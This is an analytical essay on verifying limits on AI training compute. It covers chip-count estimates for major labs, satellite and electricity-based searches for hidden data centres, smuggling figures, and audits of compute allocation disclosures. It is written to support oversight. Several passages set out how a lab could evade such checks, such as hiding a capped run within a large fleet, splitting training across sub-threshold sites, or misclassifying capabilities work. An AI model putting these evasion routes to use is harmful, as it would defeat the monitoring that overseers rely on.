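| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million | The electrical capacity OpenAI disclosed |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million | Google's chips, times an estimated share |
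| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million | An OpenAI memo about Anthropic |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million | Meta's chips, times an estimated share |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.64 million | 0.59 to 0.79 million | SpaceX's statements about its data centres |

SpaceXAI has the narrowest range because most of its chips are at two sites that SpaceX, now a listed company, has described in some detail. The ranges for Google DeepMind and Meta's lab are much wider because Epoch AI has a reasonable idea of how many chips the parent companies own, but has to judge how many go to the lab instead of to advertising, search or cloud customers. It puts DeepMind's share of Google's working chips at 32% to 67%, and calls its equivalent figure for 2024 "a fairly unprincipled guess".

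Epoch AI checks only its OpenAI estimate with a complete second model. OpenAI disclosed 1.9 gigawatts of computing capacity at the end of 2025, which converts to 1.74 million H100-equivalents. Its reported cloud spending converts to 1.64 million, which is 6% lower. For the end of 2024, however, the spending estimate is about a third higher than the capacity estimate, at 506,000 compared with 384,000.

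The Anthropic estimate began with a figure from a rival. OpenAI told its investors in a memo that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts of capacity, about three-quarters of OpenAI's own, but Anthropic's reported cloud spending in 2025 was only 42% of OpenAI's. Both figures could be right if Anthropic's capacity arrived late in the year, or if its mix of Amazon and Google chips was cheaper to rent. Epoch AI widened the range of its estimate because OpenAI was describing a competitor to people whose money it wanted. Amazon's data centres offer a partial check. Two large sites that Amazon built mainly for Anthropic held an estimated 500,000 to 700,000 H100-equivalents, but Anthropic also rents many Google and Nvidia chips.

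All of this evidence comes from a period when no lab was subject to a capacity limit. OpenAI disclosed its figure in gigawatts voluntarily, and a lab bound by an agreement could stop disclosing or misstate the number. A cross-check is most useful when one of its sources has no stake in the agreement. Suppliers' accounts are harder for the lab to manipulate, because another company prepares them and faces its own penalties for false figures.

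The estimates were also nine months old when Epoch AI published them. OpenAI's capacity had grown about 4.5-fold during 2025, and its president testified that it would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 spending. Epoch AI expects this spending to more than triple OpenAI's capacity. Anyone who used the 2025 figure to judge what OpenAI could train in December 2026 would probably be off by more than the figure's whole error range.

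### Chips on paper and chips in use

A chip that Nvidia has sold may still be in a warehouse, on a lorry or in a building without electricity. Epoch AI assumes a lag of six weeks to six months between sale and use, which matters a lot when purchases are growing fast. It estimates that Google owned about 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 but had only 3.4 million running. The lag also varies. The cloud company CoreWeave cut its installation time from about three months to weeks, while overheating racks reportedly delayed many of Nvidia's GB200 systems for months in early 2025.

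The delay before chips are running is even longer for cloud contracts than for chip purchases. In 2025 Meta reportedly signed cloud deals with CoreWeave, Google, Oracle and Nebius that would together cost it $7 billion to $8 billion a year. An analyst who converted that sum into chips would have added hundreds of thousands of H100-equivalents to their estimate of Meta's compute. CoreWeave's filing for the first quarter of 2026 suggests that this estimate would have been too high. Only two customers each provided more than 10% of CoreWeave's $2 billion revenue, and Epoch AI is nearly certain they were Microsoft and OpenAI. If so, Meta was paying CoreWeave at most about $800 million a year, a third of the rate in the contract. Epoch AI gives a 25% chance that none of Meta's rented capacity was running at the end of 2025.

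An agreement would need one rule for which shared cloud chips count toward a lab's compute, or each lab would count its rival's chips more broadly than its own. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own customers on its own chips, and these may amount to a quarter of the capacity OpenAI controls directly. Epoch AI tries to leave them out of its estimate for OpenAI, since OpenAI probably can't reassign them to training. It does include the chips that cloud companies use to serve Anthropic's models, because Anthropic pays for them.

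Companies can also transfer computing capacity without moving any chips. In May 2026 SpaceX agreed to rent its entire Colossus 1 data centre, about 280,000 H100-equivalents, to Anthropic, along with part of Colossus 2. Anyone counting chip purchases would still have attributed those chips to SpaceX's own lab rather than to Anthropic. This deal was public, but a lab hiding a breach would presumably prefer a smaller provider and a confidential contract.

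Rental prices vary so much that even a leaked invoice can lead to a wrong estimate of a rival's compute. SpaceX has a separate deal to rent 110,000 chips to Google from October 2026 for $920 million a month. If these are Nvidia's recent Blackwell chips, as Epoch AI presumes, they are equivalent to about 280,000 H100s, and the price is roughly $4.50 per H100-equivalent per hour. Epoch AI's model of Meta's rentals in 2025 uses about $1.34. An analyst who saw only the payment and applied the 2025 price would estimate that Google was renting some 940,000 H100-equivalents, more than three times the 280,000 figure.

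### How far off past estimates were

On three occasions a chip maker has disclosed a total that can be set beside an estimate by Epoch AI.

| Chips | Outside estimate | Company's figure | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Hopper, to October 2025 | 4.3 million | 4 million | 8% too high |
| Nvidia Blackwell, to October 2025 | 2.54 million | 3 million | 15% too low |
| Amazon Trainium2, to early 2026 | 2.5 million | 1.4 million | 79% too high |

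When Epoch AI fixed a bug in its Nvidia model in January 2026, the corrected Hopper estimate was higher than the number Nvidia had disclosed, so Epoch AI raised its assumed prices until the total was about where it had been. That is a sensible way to improve a model, but the small remaining error is no longer an independent test of the model's accuracy. The Blackwell figure is more informative because its gap remains and Epoch AI has not fully explained it.

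Estimates can go wrong when the supplier's accounts don't show how many chips there are, as happened with Trainium2. Amazon makes the chip largely for its own cloud and did not report the revenue in enough detail to work out a total. Epoch AI therefore started from two data centres that it thought held about a million of the chips, and scaled up based on the share of all Trainium2 chips that those sites probably held. In February 2026 Amazon announced that it had 1.4 million. The count for the two sites is compatible with that total, but the scaled-up estimate was wrong.

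Misjudging which chips a rival has can distort a compute estimate as much as miscounting them. In January 2026, after experts commented on its TPU model, Epoch AI concluded that Google had switched to newer TPU generations faster than Epoch had assumed. The revision raised its estimate of the number of TPUs by only 5%, but raised its estimate of their total computing power by 36%.

These comparisons all concern a chip maker's total output. An estimate for a single lab also requires an assumption about who ended up with the chips, so I would be surprised if its typical error were smaller than the 15% for Blackwell.

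### From chips to a training run

Suppose Lab A concludes that Lab B has a cluster of 100,000 H100s, and that the two have agreed to a cap of 2 × 10^26 FLOP on any training run. The size of a run is

training compute = chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

where utilisation is the fraction of the peak speed that the chips achieve in practice. At 10^15 FLOP per second for each chip, 40% utilisation and 90 days, this comes to about 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP, half as much again as the cap allows.

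The chip's peak speed is the only one of these inputs that Lab A really knows. The table varies the others one at a time and then all together. The range for the number of chips is about as wide, relative to its centre, as Epoch AI's range for Anthropic. The other two ranges are illustrative.

| What varies | Range | Training compute, in 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | | 3.1 |
| Number of chips | 70,000 to 145,000 | 2.2 to 4.5 |
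| Utilisation | 30% to 50% | 2.3 to 3.9 |
| Duration | 60 to 120 days | 2.1 to 4.1 |
| All three | | 1.1 to 7.5 |

The highest result is about seven times the lowest, but the three errors are unlikely to all be in the same direction. If they are independent and each range covers 90% of the probability, the combined 90% range is about 1.6 to 5.0 × 10^26, and about 85% of the probability lies above the cap. The 10^15 figure is the H100's approximate speed at 16-bit arithmetic. The chip is about twice as fast at 8-bit, so a lab that trains partly in 8-bit could do considerably more computation than the table shows.

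The 85% chance that Lab B broke the agreement depends on the assumption that the whole cluster spent the whole period on one run. At the central values, the cluster reaches the cap on day 58. If Lab B stopped the run on day 57 and used the chips to serve customers for the next month, it kept the agreement, but its purchases and cloud bills would look the same. Meta said in 2024 that it had built a cluster of 100,000 H100s to train its most advanced models, yet the largest run it disclosed the following year used 32,000. Epoch AI does not know whether Meta ever used the entire cluster for one run. An outsider who assumed that it did would have overstated the number of chips in the disclosed run by a factor of about three.

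The problem is worse for a large lab, because a breach needs only a small part of its fleet. At 40% utilisation, about 64,000 H100s can perform 2 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days. Those chips would make up 5% of Anthropic's estimated capacity at the end of 2025, and the 90% range for that estimate spans nearly fourteen times their capacity. Anthropic's entire fleet could have done the same computation in about five days.

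The run would be hard to detect from a lab's spending. Renting 64,000 H100s for 90 days at $2 an hour each costs about $280 million, less than 2% of the $16.3 billion OpenAI spent on cloud computing in 2025. For comparison, Epoch AI allows for errors of 20% in the spending reported for Anthropic. If a lab bought the chips through an intermediary, the purchase would also be hard to detect from chip sales. Nvidia had sold more than 13 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and 64,000 is about 0.5% of that. Epoch AI assigns a significant minority of the world's AI compute to "Other" owners, and a purchase of that size would not stand out among them.

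So these methods cannot reveal a breach of a 2 × 10^26 FLOP cap by any of the five labs in the table of capacities. Counting chips could show that OpenAI had complied only if the cap were far higher. At the top of the estimated range, OpenAI's fleet of 2.19 million H100-equivalents could have performed about 7 × 10^27 FLOP in 90 days, 34 times the cap in the example, and the fleet has grown since.

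Capacity estimates are more useful for checking other kinds of promise. If labs agreed not to expand their total capacity, an outsider should notice one that doubled its number of chips, though probably not one that added 20%. A small lab with a few thousand known chips could also show fairly convincingly that it lacked the compute for a frontier training run, as long as it could account for what it rented. Otherwise, the estimates mainly give an inspector a total to compare with what a lab declares.

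### The US rule on remote access to chips

The public record is weakest on rented chips, and a new American rule may improve it for one group of customers. Since 2009 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls, had held that those controls did not cover computing power provided through the cloud. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, explains that a Chinese company that needed a licence to import an advanced chip could therefore rent the same chip in a third country, from a data centre that needed no licence to provide it.

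The Bureau of Industry and Security narrowed that exception on 19 November 2026. Its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to supply advanced chips if the supplier knows they are for a data centre that will provide significant computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. A data centre that takes on such customers after it has the chips needs a licence then, and those already serving them have until 17 February 2027 to get one. Suppliers and data centres must also check who directly or indirectly owns or controls their customers.

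According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), "significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance. This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H100 scores 1,979 × 8 = 15,832, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. In 90 days at 40% utilisation, that many chips perform about 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP, a little over 1% of the cap in the example above. A Chinese lab that rented enough chips in one place for a frontier training run would far exceed the threshold.

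Large rentals of this kind should therefore produce licence applications and customer checks for the first time, and an investigator could compare these with a Chinese lab's declarations. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, where the bureau sees a high risk of diversion. It exempts chips for companies with American headquarters or parents if the exporter files reports, and those reports may add some evidence about American firms' data centres in the five countries.

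The new record will have large gaps. The US government normally keeps licence applications confidential, so it may learn things that a rival lab never will. The threshold applies to a single data centre or to several that are linked, so a customer could stay below it by renting 700 H100s at each of a dozen unconnected sites. This would be awkward for one big pretraining job but would work well for running a finished model. Commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops and social media companies, are also exempt, and this exemption depends on what the customer does with the chips. The remote-access requirement does not cover an American lab that rents from an American cloud, so OpenAI would learn nothing new about Anthropic from it.

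## Searching for undeclared data centres

Chips that a lab acquires secretly still need a building, and they use electricity and give off heat day and night. A rival that can't trace the payments can therefore look for the site. This works well for the largest sites, but detection quickly gets harder as sites get smaller.

### From chips to megawatts

Nvidia rates its server with eight H100s at 10.2 kilowatts, or about 1.28 kilowatts per chip. In practice these servers run at about 80% of that rating, according to Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, so 100,000 H100s draw about 102 megawatts (MW). Other computing equipment adds about 14%, and cooling and electrical losses add another 20% or so at an efficient site. Both percentages come from Epoch AI's *Methodology*. The total is

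102 MW × 1.14 × 1.2 ≈ 140 MW

The table scales this down. The last column uses the compute formula from the previous section, with 40% utilisation. The bottom row uses Parshall's own power figure, which assumes less efficient cooling.

| H100s | Average power | American homes that use as much | Training compute in 90 days, in FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 140 MW | 117,000 | 3.1 × 10^26 |
| 10,000 | 14 MW | 12,000 | 3.1 × 10^25 |
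| 1,000 | 1.4 MW | 1,200 | 3.1 × 10^24 |
| 16 | 0.026 MW | 20 | 5 × 10^22 |

A 140 MW site needs a substation (a yard full of transformers) or a row of gas turbines. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of superhuman AI until it is safe, published a draft treaty called *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). The draft notes that even public satellite images show the transmission lines that feed aluminium smelters, which need comparable power. The site also has to shed heat, usually through rows of large fans on the roof or beside the walls. Builders clear land and pour foundations for months beforehand, and the chips arrive in shipments that may cross several borders and leave customs records.

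Most of these signs are much weaker at 10,000 chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) puts the limit of reliable satellite detection at about 10 MW, and a 10,000-chip site is only just above that. At the density Parshall assumes for a larger site, 1,000 H100s would need only about 200 square metres of floor, plus some room for cooling. They could fit in part of an existing commercial building, so satellite images would show no construction.

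### Satellite images of Ajman and Memphis

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares company statements about two large sites with what an analyst could see in satellite images. The first site is in Ajman, United Arab Emirates, where the construction firm Khazna announced a 100 MW data centre in October 2024. The analyst used free images from Google Earth and the European satellite Sentinel-2, which produces images with ten-metre pixels.

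Khazna said on 15 October 2024 that it had broken ground, and an image from the day before shows the outline of the site and disturbed soil. In a press release on 21 April 2025, it said the steel structures were complete. But an image from 3 April shows bare ground where the eastern end of the main hall would stand, and the steel was only nearing completion in late August. Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures". Its timetable also slipped, from operation by the third quarter of 2025 to completion of a first phase in December 2026.

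Comparing dated images with dated statements can expose a company that overstated its progress, as Khazna did, or a lab that understated it to hide a breach of an agreement. This works only if the observer knows where to look. The earliest Ajman image, from May 2024, shows two fenced construction yards and some white storage units. An analyst who found it without knowing about the later announcement would have had no reason to suspect a data centre.

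The second site is Colossus in Memphis, Tennessee, which xAI built to train its models. An image from October 2025 shows three substations. The local utility had published the capacity of two of them, 8 MW and 150 MW. The third looked about as big as the 150 MW one, so the analyst inferred that it had the same capacity, which the utility's announcements confirmed. An estimate from the cooling equipment gave 200 to 500 MW. That range includes the announced 300 MW but is too wide to show whether a site is keeping to a 300 MW limit.

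The images also show that xAI broke a rule in Memphis. It had permission for 15 temporary gas turbines, but by April 2025 aerial photographs from a specially commissioned flight showed 35, which the Federation of American Scientists calls a clear violation. A satellite image would probably have been good enough. After public complaints, xAI began to remove the extra turbines, and the October satellite image shows 12. Outsiders could detect this breach because the address was public, the permit gave an exact number, and the turbines stood outdoors where they could be counted from above. A limit on training runs would be harder to check this way because it gives outsiders nothing as easy to count.

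The Federation's analyst concludes that satellite images are better for following construction than for watching a finished site. Clouds can block the view, a recent high-resolution image can cost thousands of dollars, and the roof hides the chips. The analyst also doubts that anyone could reliably find even very large data centres without already knowing roughly where they are, because the buildings can look too generic. The 10 MW limit therefore looks optimistic for searching a whole country, though it is probably about right for recognising a data centre in a close-up.

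Infrared images might help, since they show heat. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes them as particularly promising for finding concealed sites. HotSat-2, a commercial satellite launched in March 2026, can pick out heat sources 3.5 metres across, but the Federation leaves its use on data centres to future research.

### How much of the world's AI compute outsiders have located

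Epoch AI has the most detailed public map of AI data centres. At its launch in November 2025, the map covered 13 American sites with about 15% of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. Its *AI data centers* reports that the map covered 86 sites and 44% of the compute by September 2026. The estimated share for 3 December is 46%, with a 90% range of 30% to 79%. The range is wide partly because nobody knows the world total exactly.

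Most of the discoveries start with a written source. For instance, after the New York Times reported that Amazon was building in Mississippi, Epoch AI searched images of Madison County until it recognised buildings like those at an Amazon site in Indiana. Permits add details that images lack. American data centres normally need an air quality permit for their diesel backup generators, and the application may list the number of generators, the planned buildings and the owner. Sometimes images alone are enough to find a site. While looking for one of Meta's sites in Ohio, Epoch AI came across others belonging to Amazon and Microsoft.

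Epoch AI estimates a site's power by counting its cooling units and measuring their fans. At a Google building in Omaha, it saw seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres wide, and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, almost exactly the figure implied by a permit. It expects 80% of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. For a site with 100,000 H100 chips, that range corresponds to estimates of about 71,000 to 140,000 chips.

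Some errors are much larger. Epoch AI mistook one type of cooling equipment for another and first put a Microsoft building in Wisconsin at 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for its size. Amazon's standard building has no obvious fans on the outside, yet it can house tens of thousands of AI chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips are packed more densely, but a lab trying to hide a data centre could accept that drawback.

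The method also works in a country that publishes little. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* dates the growth of a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia building by building. Satellites record different colours at slightly different moments, so a turning fan leaves coloured fringes in the image. The researchers used these fringes, along with water vapour above the towers and cars parked outside, to tell working buildings from finished shells. One building was structurally almost complete in February 2025 but showed clear signs of operation only in May 2026. The site now has an estimated 81,000 H100-equivalents. Turning fans don't reveal what the chips are being used for.

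Epoch AI's map of data centres is missing half of the world's compute. Epoch looks for large sites that opened in 2024 or later, so it leaves out many older and smaller ones. Most of the missing compute is not hidden, but a secret site would be among the hundreds of ordinary buildings that nobody has checked yet.

### Tracking chips from the factory

Inspectors could avoid having to search for chips by tracking each one from the factory. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) gives three reasons for preferring this approach.

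A state could probably hide a site with 5,000 chips. Such a site needs about 6 MW before cooling, and the world already had around 500 data centres with more than 10 MW, any of which could house it. Chips also keep doing more computation per watt, so the same amount of training needs less electricity each year.

Their second reason is that AI chips are closer to what an agreement regulates. When they wrote, more than 80% of the electricity used by data centres went to other kinds of computing. Inspecting every large data centre would mostly turn up servers for email and shopping sites, and would mean asking governments to open the buildings that house their classified networks.

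Finally, few factories can make these chips. Scher and Thiergart count fewer than 20 that matter. Koopmanschap and Barten add that three companies make the fast memory the chips need, and one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the most advanced circuits. They argue that tracking chips from the factory works even when an agreement covers very small clusters, because each chip has its own record. Searching for buildings gets harder as clusters shrink, because more buildings could hold one.

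Scher and Thiergart still recommend both a chip register and searches for undeclared sites, and the chips already in circulation are a good reason to do both. A register that began next year would cover new chips but would not locate those sold earlier. When Koopmanschap and Barten wrote, Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to an owner. Much of the remainder belongs to Chinese companies or to smaller known owners, but Koopmanschap and Barten think that hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner. Searching for sites is one way to find these chips, and it also checks the register, since finding an unexplained building full of chips would show that the register had missed some.

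### How many chips go missing

Chip smuggling into China shows how well today's much looser controls work. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought in about 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025 (90% range 290,000 to 1.6 million). The central estimate is about a third of China's total AI compute. In 90 days at 40% utilisation, that many chips could perform about 2 × 10^27 FLOP, ten times the cap in the previous section's example. However, the chips are unlikely to be in one place, because many of the known sales involved dozens or hundreds of chips.

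Epoch AI estimated this figure in two ways. On the export side, it added up the chips reported in indictments and press investigations, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusted the total for false allegations and undetected cases. It assumed that 10% to 80% of smuggling is detected, with 25% as the central guess. This assumption widens the range more than any other. On the Chinese side, it multiplied the number of sellers by how much each probably sold. The two calculations gave medians of about 530,000 and 700,000.

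Other estimates are similar but not independent. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, put the number for 2024 alone at around 140,000 chips. The newsletter ChinaTalk built on that figure to reach 452,000 H100-equivalents for the whole period, and Epoch AI used much of the CNAS model to calculate resales. If CNAS misjudged how many chips a typical seller handles, all three estimates are wrong in the same direction.

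Trade statistics are a more independent check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The $3.2 billion difference is consistent with large-scale smuggling, but it can't be used to identify individual shipments. Researchers who look for those in public records find far less. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, found 50 shipments worth about $13.4 million that were diverted through Vietnam, India and Malaysia, and 56 restricted chips that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought. C4ADS says these cases almost certainly understate the total.

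Counting the chips at a buyer's sites can reveal a shortfall that sales records alone would not show. Epoch AI cites press reports that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia found the equivalent of some 86,000 at its sites. Nobody has proved in court where the other 50,000 are. For a chip register to work, someone would have to make this comparison repeatedly for every large buyer.

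All these estimates come from indictments, brokers and customs data. None of them depends on anyone having seen the buildings the chips went to, even though chips with this much computing power would draw well over half a gigawatt if they were all running.

### Training spread over many small sites

Ordinary pretraining needs chips close together because they exchange results at every step, but researchers have developed methods that need far less communication. Each site trains its own copy of the model for a while, and the sites then combine their changes over an ordinary network connection. Scher and Thiergart imagine 20 data centres with 5,000 chips each doing the work of one with 100,000. They note that even a 30% higher cost would not deter a government that wanted to cheat.

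MIRI's draft treaty tries to prevent this with a very low threshold. Anyone with a cluster more powerful than 16 H100s would have to register it and accept monitoring. Chips in different places count as one cluster if they work together or if the connections between them are faster than 25 gigabits per second, a speed MIRI thought too slow for serious training.

In April 2026 a member of MIRI's team described a weakness in this rule. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) reports a computer simulation that extrapolates from small published experiments to much larger training runs. The simulation suggested that many islands, each below the threshold, could train a powerful model over slow connections. The treaty already forbade this, but an inspector who found one island would see only a small, legal cluster, and its owner could deny any link to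 the others. Even if splitting up the work didn't make training less efficient, the 64,000 H100s in the previous section's example would have to be spread over 4,000 islands of 16.

The remedy is a second threshold, which would also require owners to register any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory on its AI chips, the amount in 16 H100s. Each island has to hold a complete copy of the model, so a limit on memory also limits the model's size. A smaller model can reach the same quality only by training on more data, which takes more computation. MIRI estimates that the change nearly doubles the cost of a secret frontier training run and requires five times as many islands, so technicians would have to set up and maintain tens of thousands of sites. MIRI says this closes the loophole, but it would only make cheating much more expensive, and only if the simulation is right about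 training runs far larger than any that people have attempted this way.

Electricity companies could find clusters of AI chips that are too small for satellites to detect. A cluster of 16 H100s, for example, draws about 26 kilowatts, which is about 20 times what an American home uses. Its power draw is also nearly the same day and night, while a typical business averages only about half its peak. Parshall looked at measurements from 796 buildings that average more than 50 kilowatts and found only six with a load as steady as such a cluster's. A cluster with its own electricity meter should therefore stand out.

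An island that shares a meter with a much bigger business does not stand out, so inspectors would have to visit possible hosts. Parshall estimates that in many scenarios they would need about 30,000 visits a year for a 95% chance of finding at least one island in a secret network. The US workplace safety agency already carries out roughly that many inspections. A single large hidden site is easier to rule out. Parshall calculates that 20,000 H100s, enough for 10^27 FLOP in two years, would draw about 32 MW, and only about fifty American industrial sites use enough electricity to hide that.

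The detection of electricity theft in British Columbia is an encouraging precedent. At the peak, cannabis growers were stealing electricity at some 4,000 sites, each of which Parshall estimates used 20 to 40 kilowatts, about as much as a 16-chip island. The utility cut the theft by more than 80% by comparing the power entering each part of the network with the power recorded on customers' meters. A lab that paid its bills would leave no such discrepancy, so an investigator would have to rely on the steady load instead. Parshall also leaves out sites that generate their own power.

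Scher and Thiergart thought a 6 MW site was too small to find by its power use, while Parshall thinks utilities can find one that uses 26 kW. But Parshall is considering a private company in a country whose government wants to catch it and can obtain the meter readings. Scher and Thiergart are worried about a government that hides its own sites and would also control the readings.

### What rivals can see and what only states can find out

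Wasil and colleagues separate the methods a state can use on its own from those that need the other side's permission. A rival company can use fewer methods of either kind than a state can, because it has no customs service, spies or right to enter a building.

| Evidence | Rival company | Government, at home | Government, abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images from above | Commercial satellites and hired aircraft | The same, plus its own satellites and aircraft | Commercial and spy satellites |
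| Permits | Whatever is public | All of them | Whatever is public |
| Chip shipments | Trade statistics and some shipment data | Full customs records | Its own export records and what allies share |
| Payments | Public accounts | Banks' reports of suspicious transactions | What its intelligence services or allies can obtain |
| Electricity meters | Nothing | Utility data, within privacy law | Only through espionage or an agreement |
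| The inside of the building | Nothing without an invitation | Inspection under domestic law | Only if an agreement allows it |

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) treat the search for hidden data centres as a separate task from checking declared ones. They list intelligence agencies, interviews and insiders who report a site among the main ways to find them, with satellite images only as a supplement. Other parties can't easily check intelligence, however. A government that learned of a secret site by intercepting messages might be unable to show anyone how it knew, whereas a company can publish a satellite image. MIRI's treaty suggests that governments share electricity data because it is usually less sensitive than other intelligence.

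A big American lab currently has little reason to build a secret data centre, because it could hide a forbidden training run among the chips it already operates openly. A secret site becomes attractive only once somebody is checking what the lab's declared computers do.

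## Auditing what declared computers are used for

Even if Lab A knew exactly how many chips Lab B had and where they were, it would still have to find out what Lab B was using them for. The simplest way to start is to require Lab B to keep a written record of what it uses the chips for.

### A public account of each lab's compute

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose "verified compute allocation disclosures". Each lab would regularly publish how it divides its compute between uses, and an outside auditor would check the figures.

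The lab first logs every job its chips run. Each entry records who started the job, when it ran, the type of chip and the number of chip-hours. Entries for research jobs also link to the code and data, and to any AI agents involved in starting the job or started by it. Entries for customer requests name the model and normally include the conversation. Some customers have agreements that the lab won't keep their conversations, so auditors can't read them.

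Next, the lab uses AI classifiers and human reviewers to decide which jobs count as capabilities R&D. It converts the compute from its different chips into a common unit and estimates how much of the fleet sat idle. It publishes the resulting split of compute, perhaps every two weeks, with an estimate of the error and any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve. The lab also describes about 30 projects that it did not count as capabilities work, drawn at random in proportion to the compute they used.

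Dean and Larsen illustrate the split with two invented disclosures. The small remainder in each column is customer traffic that the lab also trains on, and it counts towards capabilities.

| Use of compute | Without pacing | With pacing |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities R&D | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Checking for misuse by customers | 4% | 11% |
| Other R&D, such as safety research | 4% | 11% |
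| Idle | 7% | 7% |

In the version on the AI Futures Project's blog, they estimate that a 15% cap on capabilities compute from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself ever faster, by about a year. They think a year is most likely too little to prevent an AI takeover, and would use the time to set up something stricter. They published quickly and have little confidence in any single detail.

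A cap on the share of compute used for capabilities R&D doesn't limit the amount, because the total can grow. Fifteen percent of a fleet 4.3 times as large is as much compute as 64% of the present one, and OpenAI's capacity grew about 4.5-fold in 2025. After another year of similar growth, a lab under the cap would be doing as much capabilities R&D as it did before the cap.

Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that nearly every proposal for slowing AI needs these disclosures, because a lab can use unmonitored compute to break almost any rule. To check that researchers are waiting 60 days before using a new model, for instance, an auditor has to know that no internal job is running it. Lifland divides the audit into confirming that the visible compute is used as the lab says and confirming that no other compute exists.

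### How a disclosure could mislead

The diagram of the scheme marks seven possible attacks. Dean and Larsen are particularly worried about two of them: a lab could use outside compute without counting it, or classify capabilities work as something else. A lab that wants a low number could do either without an outright lie, by interpreting every doubtful case in its own favour, and each decision might look defensible.

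Executives could also lie, or a group of employees could deceive management. Dean and Larsen therefore want labs to publish the figures in documents where false statements have consequences. They would start with the safety frameworks that large developers publish under SB 53, a California law, and move to financial disclosures as soon as possible. They expect a chief executive who might be liable for the figures to work hard to get them right.

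The audit depends on how capabilities work is defined. Dean and Larsen include anything that makes models more capable, even if it also makes them safer. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, point out that the most robust definition would include everything an AI company does. They prefer a narrower one, partly so that labs can put their remaining compute into safety. But they would rather count harmless work as capabilities R&D than miss useful capabilities work. They also leave out activities that use very little compute.

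Counting research toward the cap whenever it might improve the next model is sensible if labs are going to try to get around the definition, but it would also lead some labs to drop safety projects. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) warns that ambiguous accounting rules create loopholes, and also that the rules should not discourage responsible work on risks. For example, if a method for finding errors in a model's reasoning might also improve the next model, a lab under a 15% cap has to count that work against the same budget as its most valuable research.

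### What an error of 6% could hide

Dean and Larsen do not think the basic scheme could verify a slowdown, because labs would be under heavy pressure to cheat. They argue that additional auditing measures could limit the error to about 6% even under that pressure. In their summary of those measures, they do not specify what the 6% is a share of, and the two obvious readings imply very different amounts of hidden research.

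If the 6% is a share of all the lab's compute, a lab that reports 15% for capabilities R&D could be using 21%, which is 40% more than the cap allows. If it is 6% of the capabilities figure, the true share could be no higher than 15.9%. The first reading seems more natural, since the disclosure gives every figure as a share of total compute, and it is also safer for a rival to assume.

Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic had 1.19 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. A lab of that size could hide about 71,000 chips under the broader reading. At 40% utilisation, those chips could complete a training run of 2 × 10^26 FLOP in 81 days. Under the narrower reading, the lab could hide about 10,700 chips, and the same run would take almost a year and a half.

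How much this error matters depends on what the labs promised. A 15% cap still allows a lab to do some capabilities R&D, and its permitted chips could complete that run in about 32 days. Exceeding the cap by six percentage points would speed up the lab's research, but the lab would still have far less compute for that research than the 64% in the example without pacing. If the labs had agreed to stop training altogether, the same error would be large enough to conceal a serious breach. The 6% bound rests on argument, and nobody has yet tested it on a lab that was trying to beat the audit.

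### Re-checking records at random

An auditor cannot examine millions of log entries, but a random sample can be enough. Suppose that 1% of the entries are false and that the auditor would recognise a false one. Checking 300 entries then gives the auditor about a 95% chance of finding at least one false entry, because the chance that all 300 checks find nothing wrong is 0.99^300, or about 5%. The size of the log hardly matters, as long as the lab does not know in advance which entries the auditor will choose.

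To have a 95% chance of finding a false entry, an auditor needs to make roughly three checks divided by the share of entries that are false. If 0.1% are false, the auditor needs about 3,000 checks, and 300 would have only a 26% chance of finding one. But a lab that kept cheating at that rate would face a new sample every fortnight. After a year, or 26 rounds of 300 checks, its chance of having escaped detection would be about 0.04%, though it would have had the use of the compute for that year.

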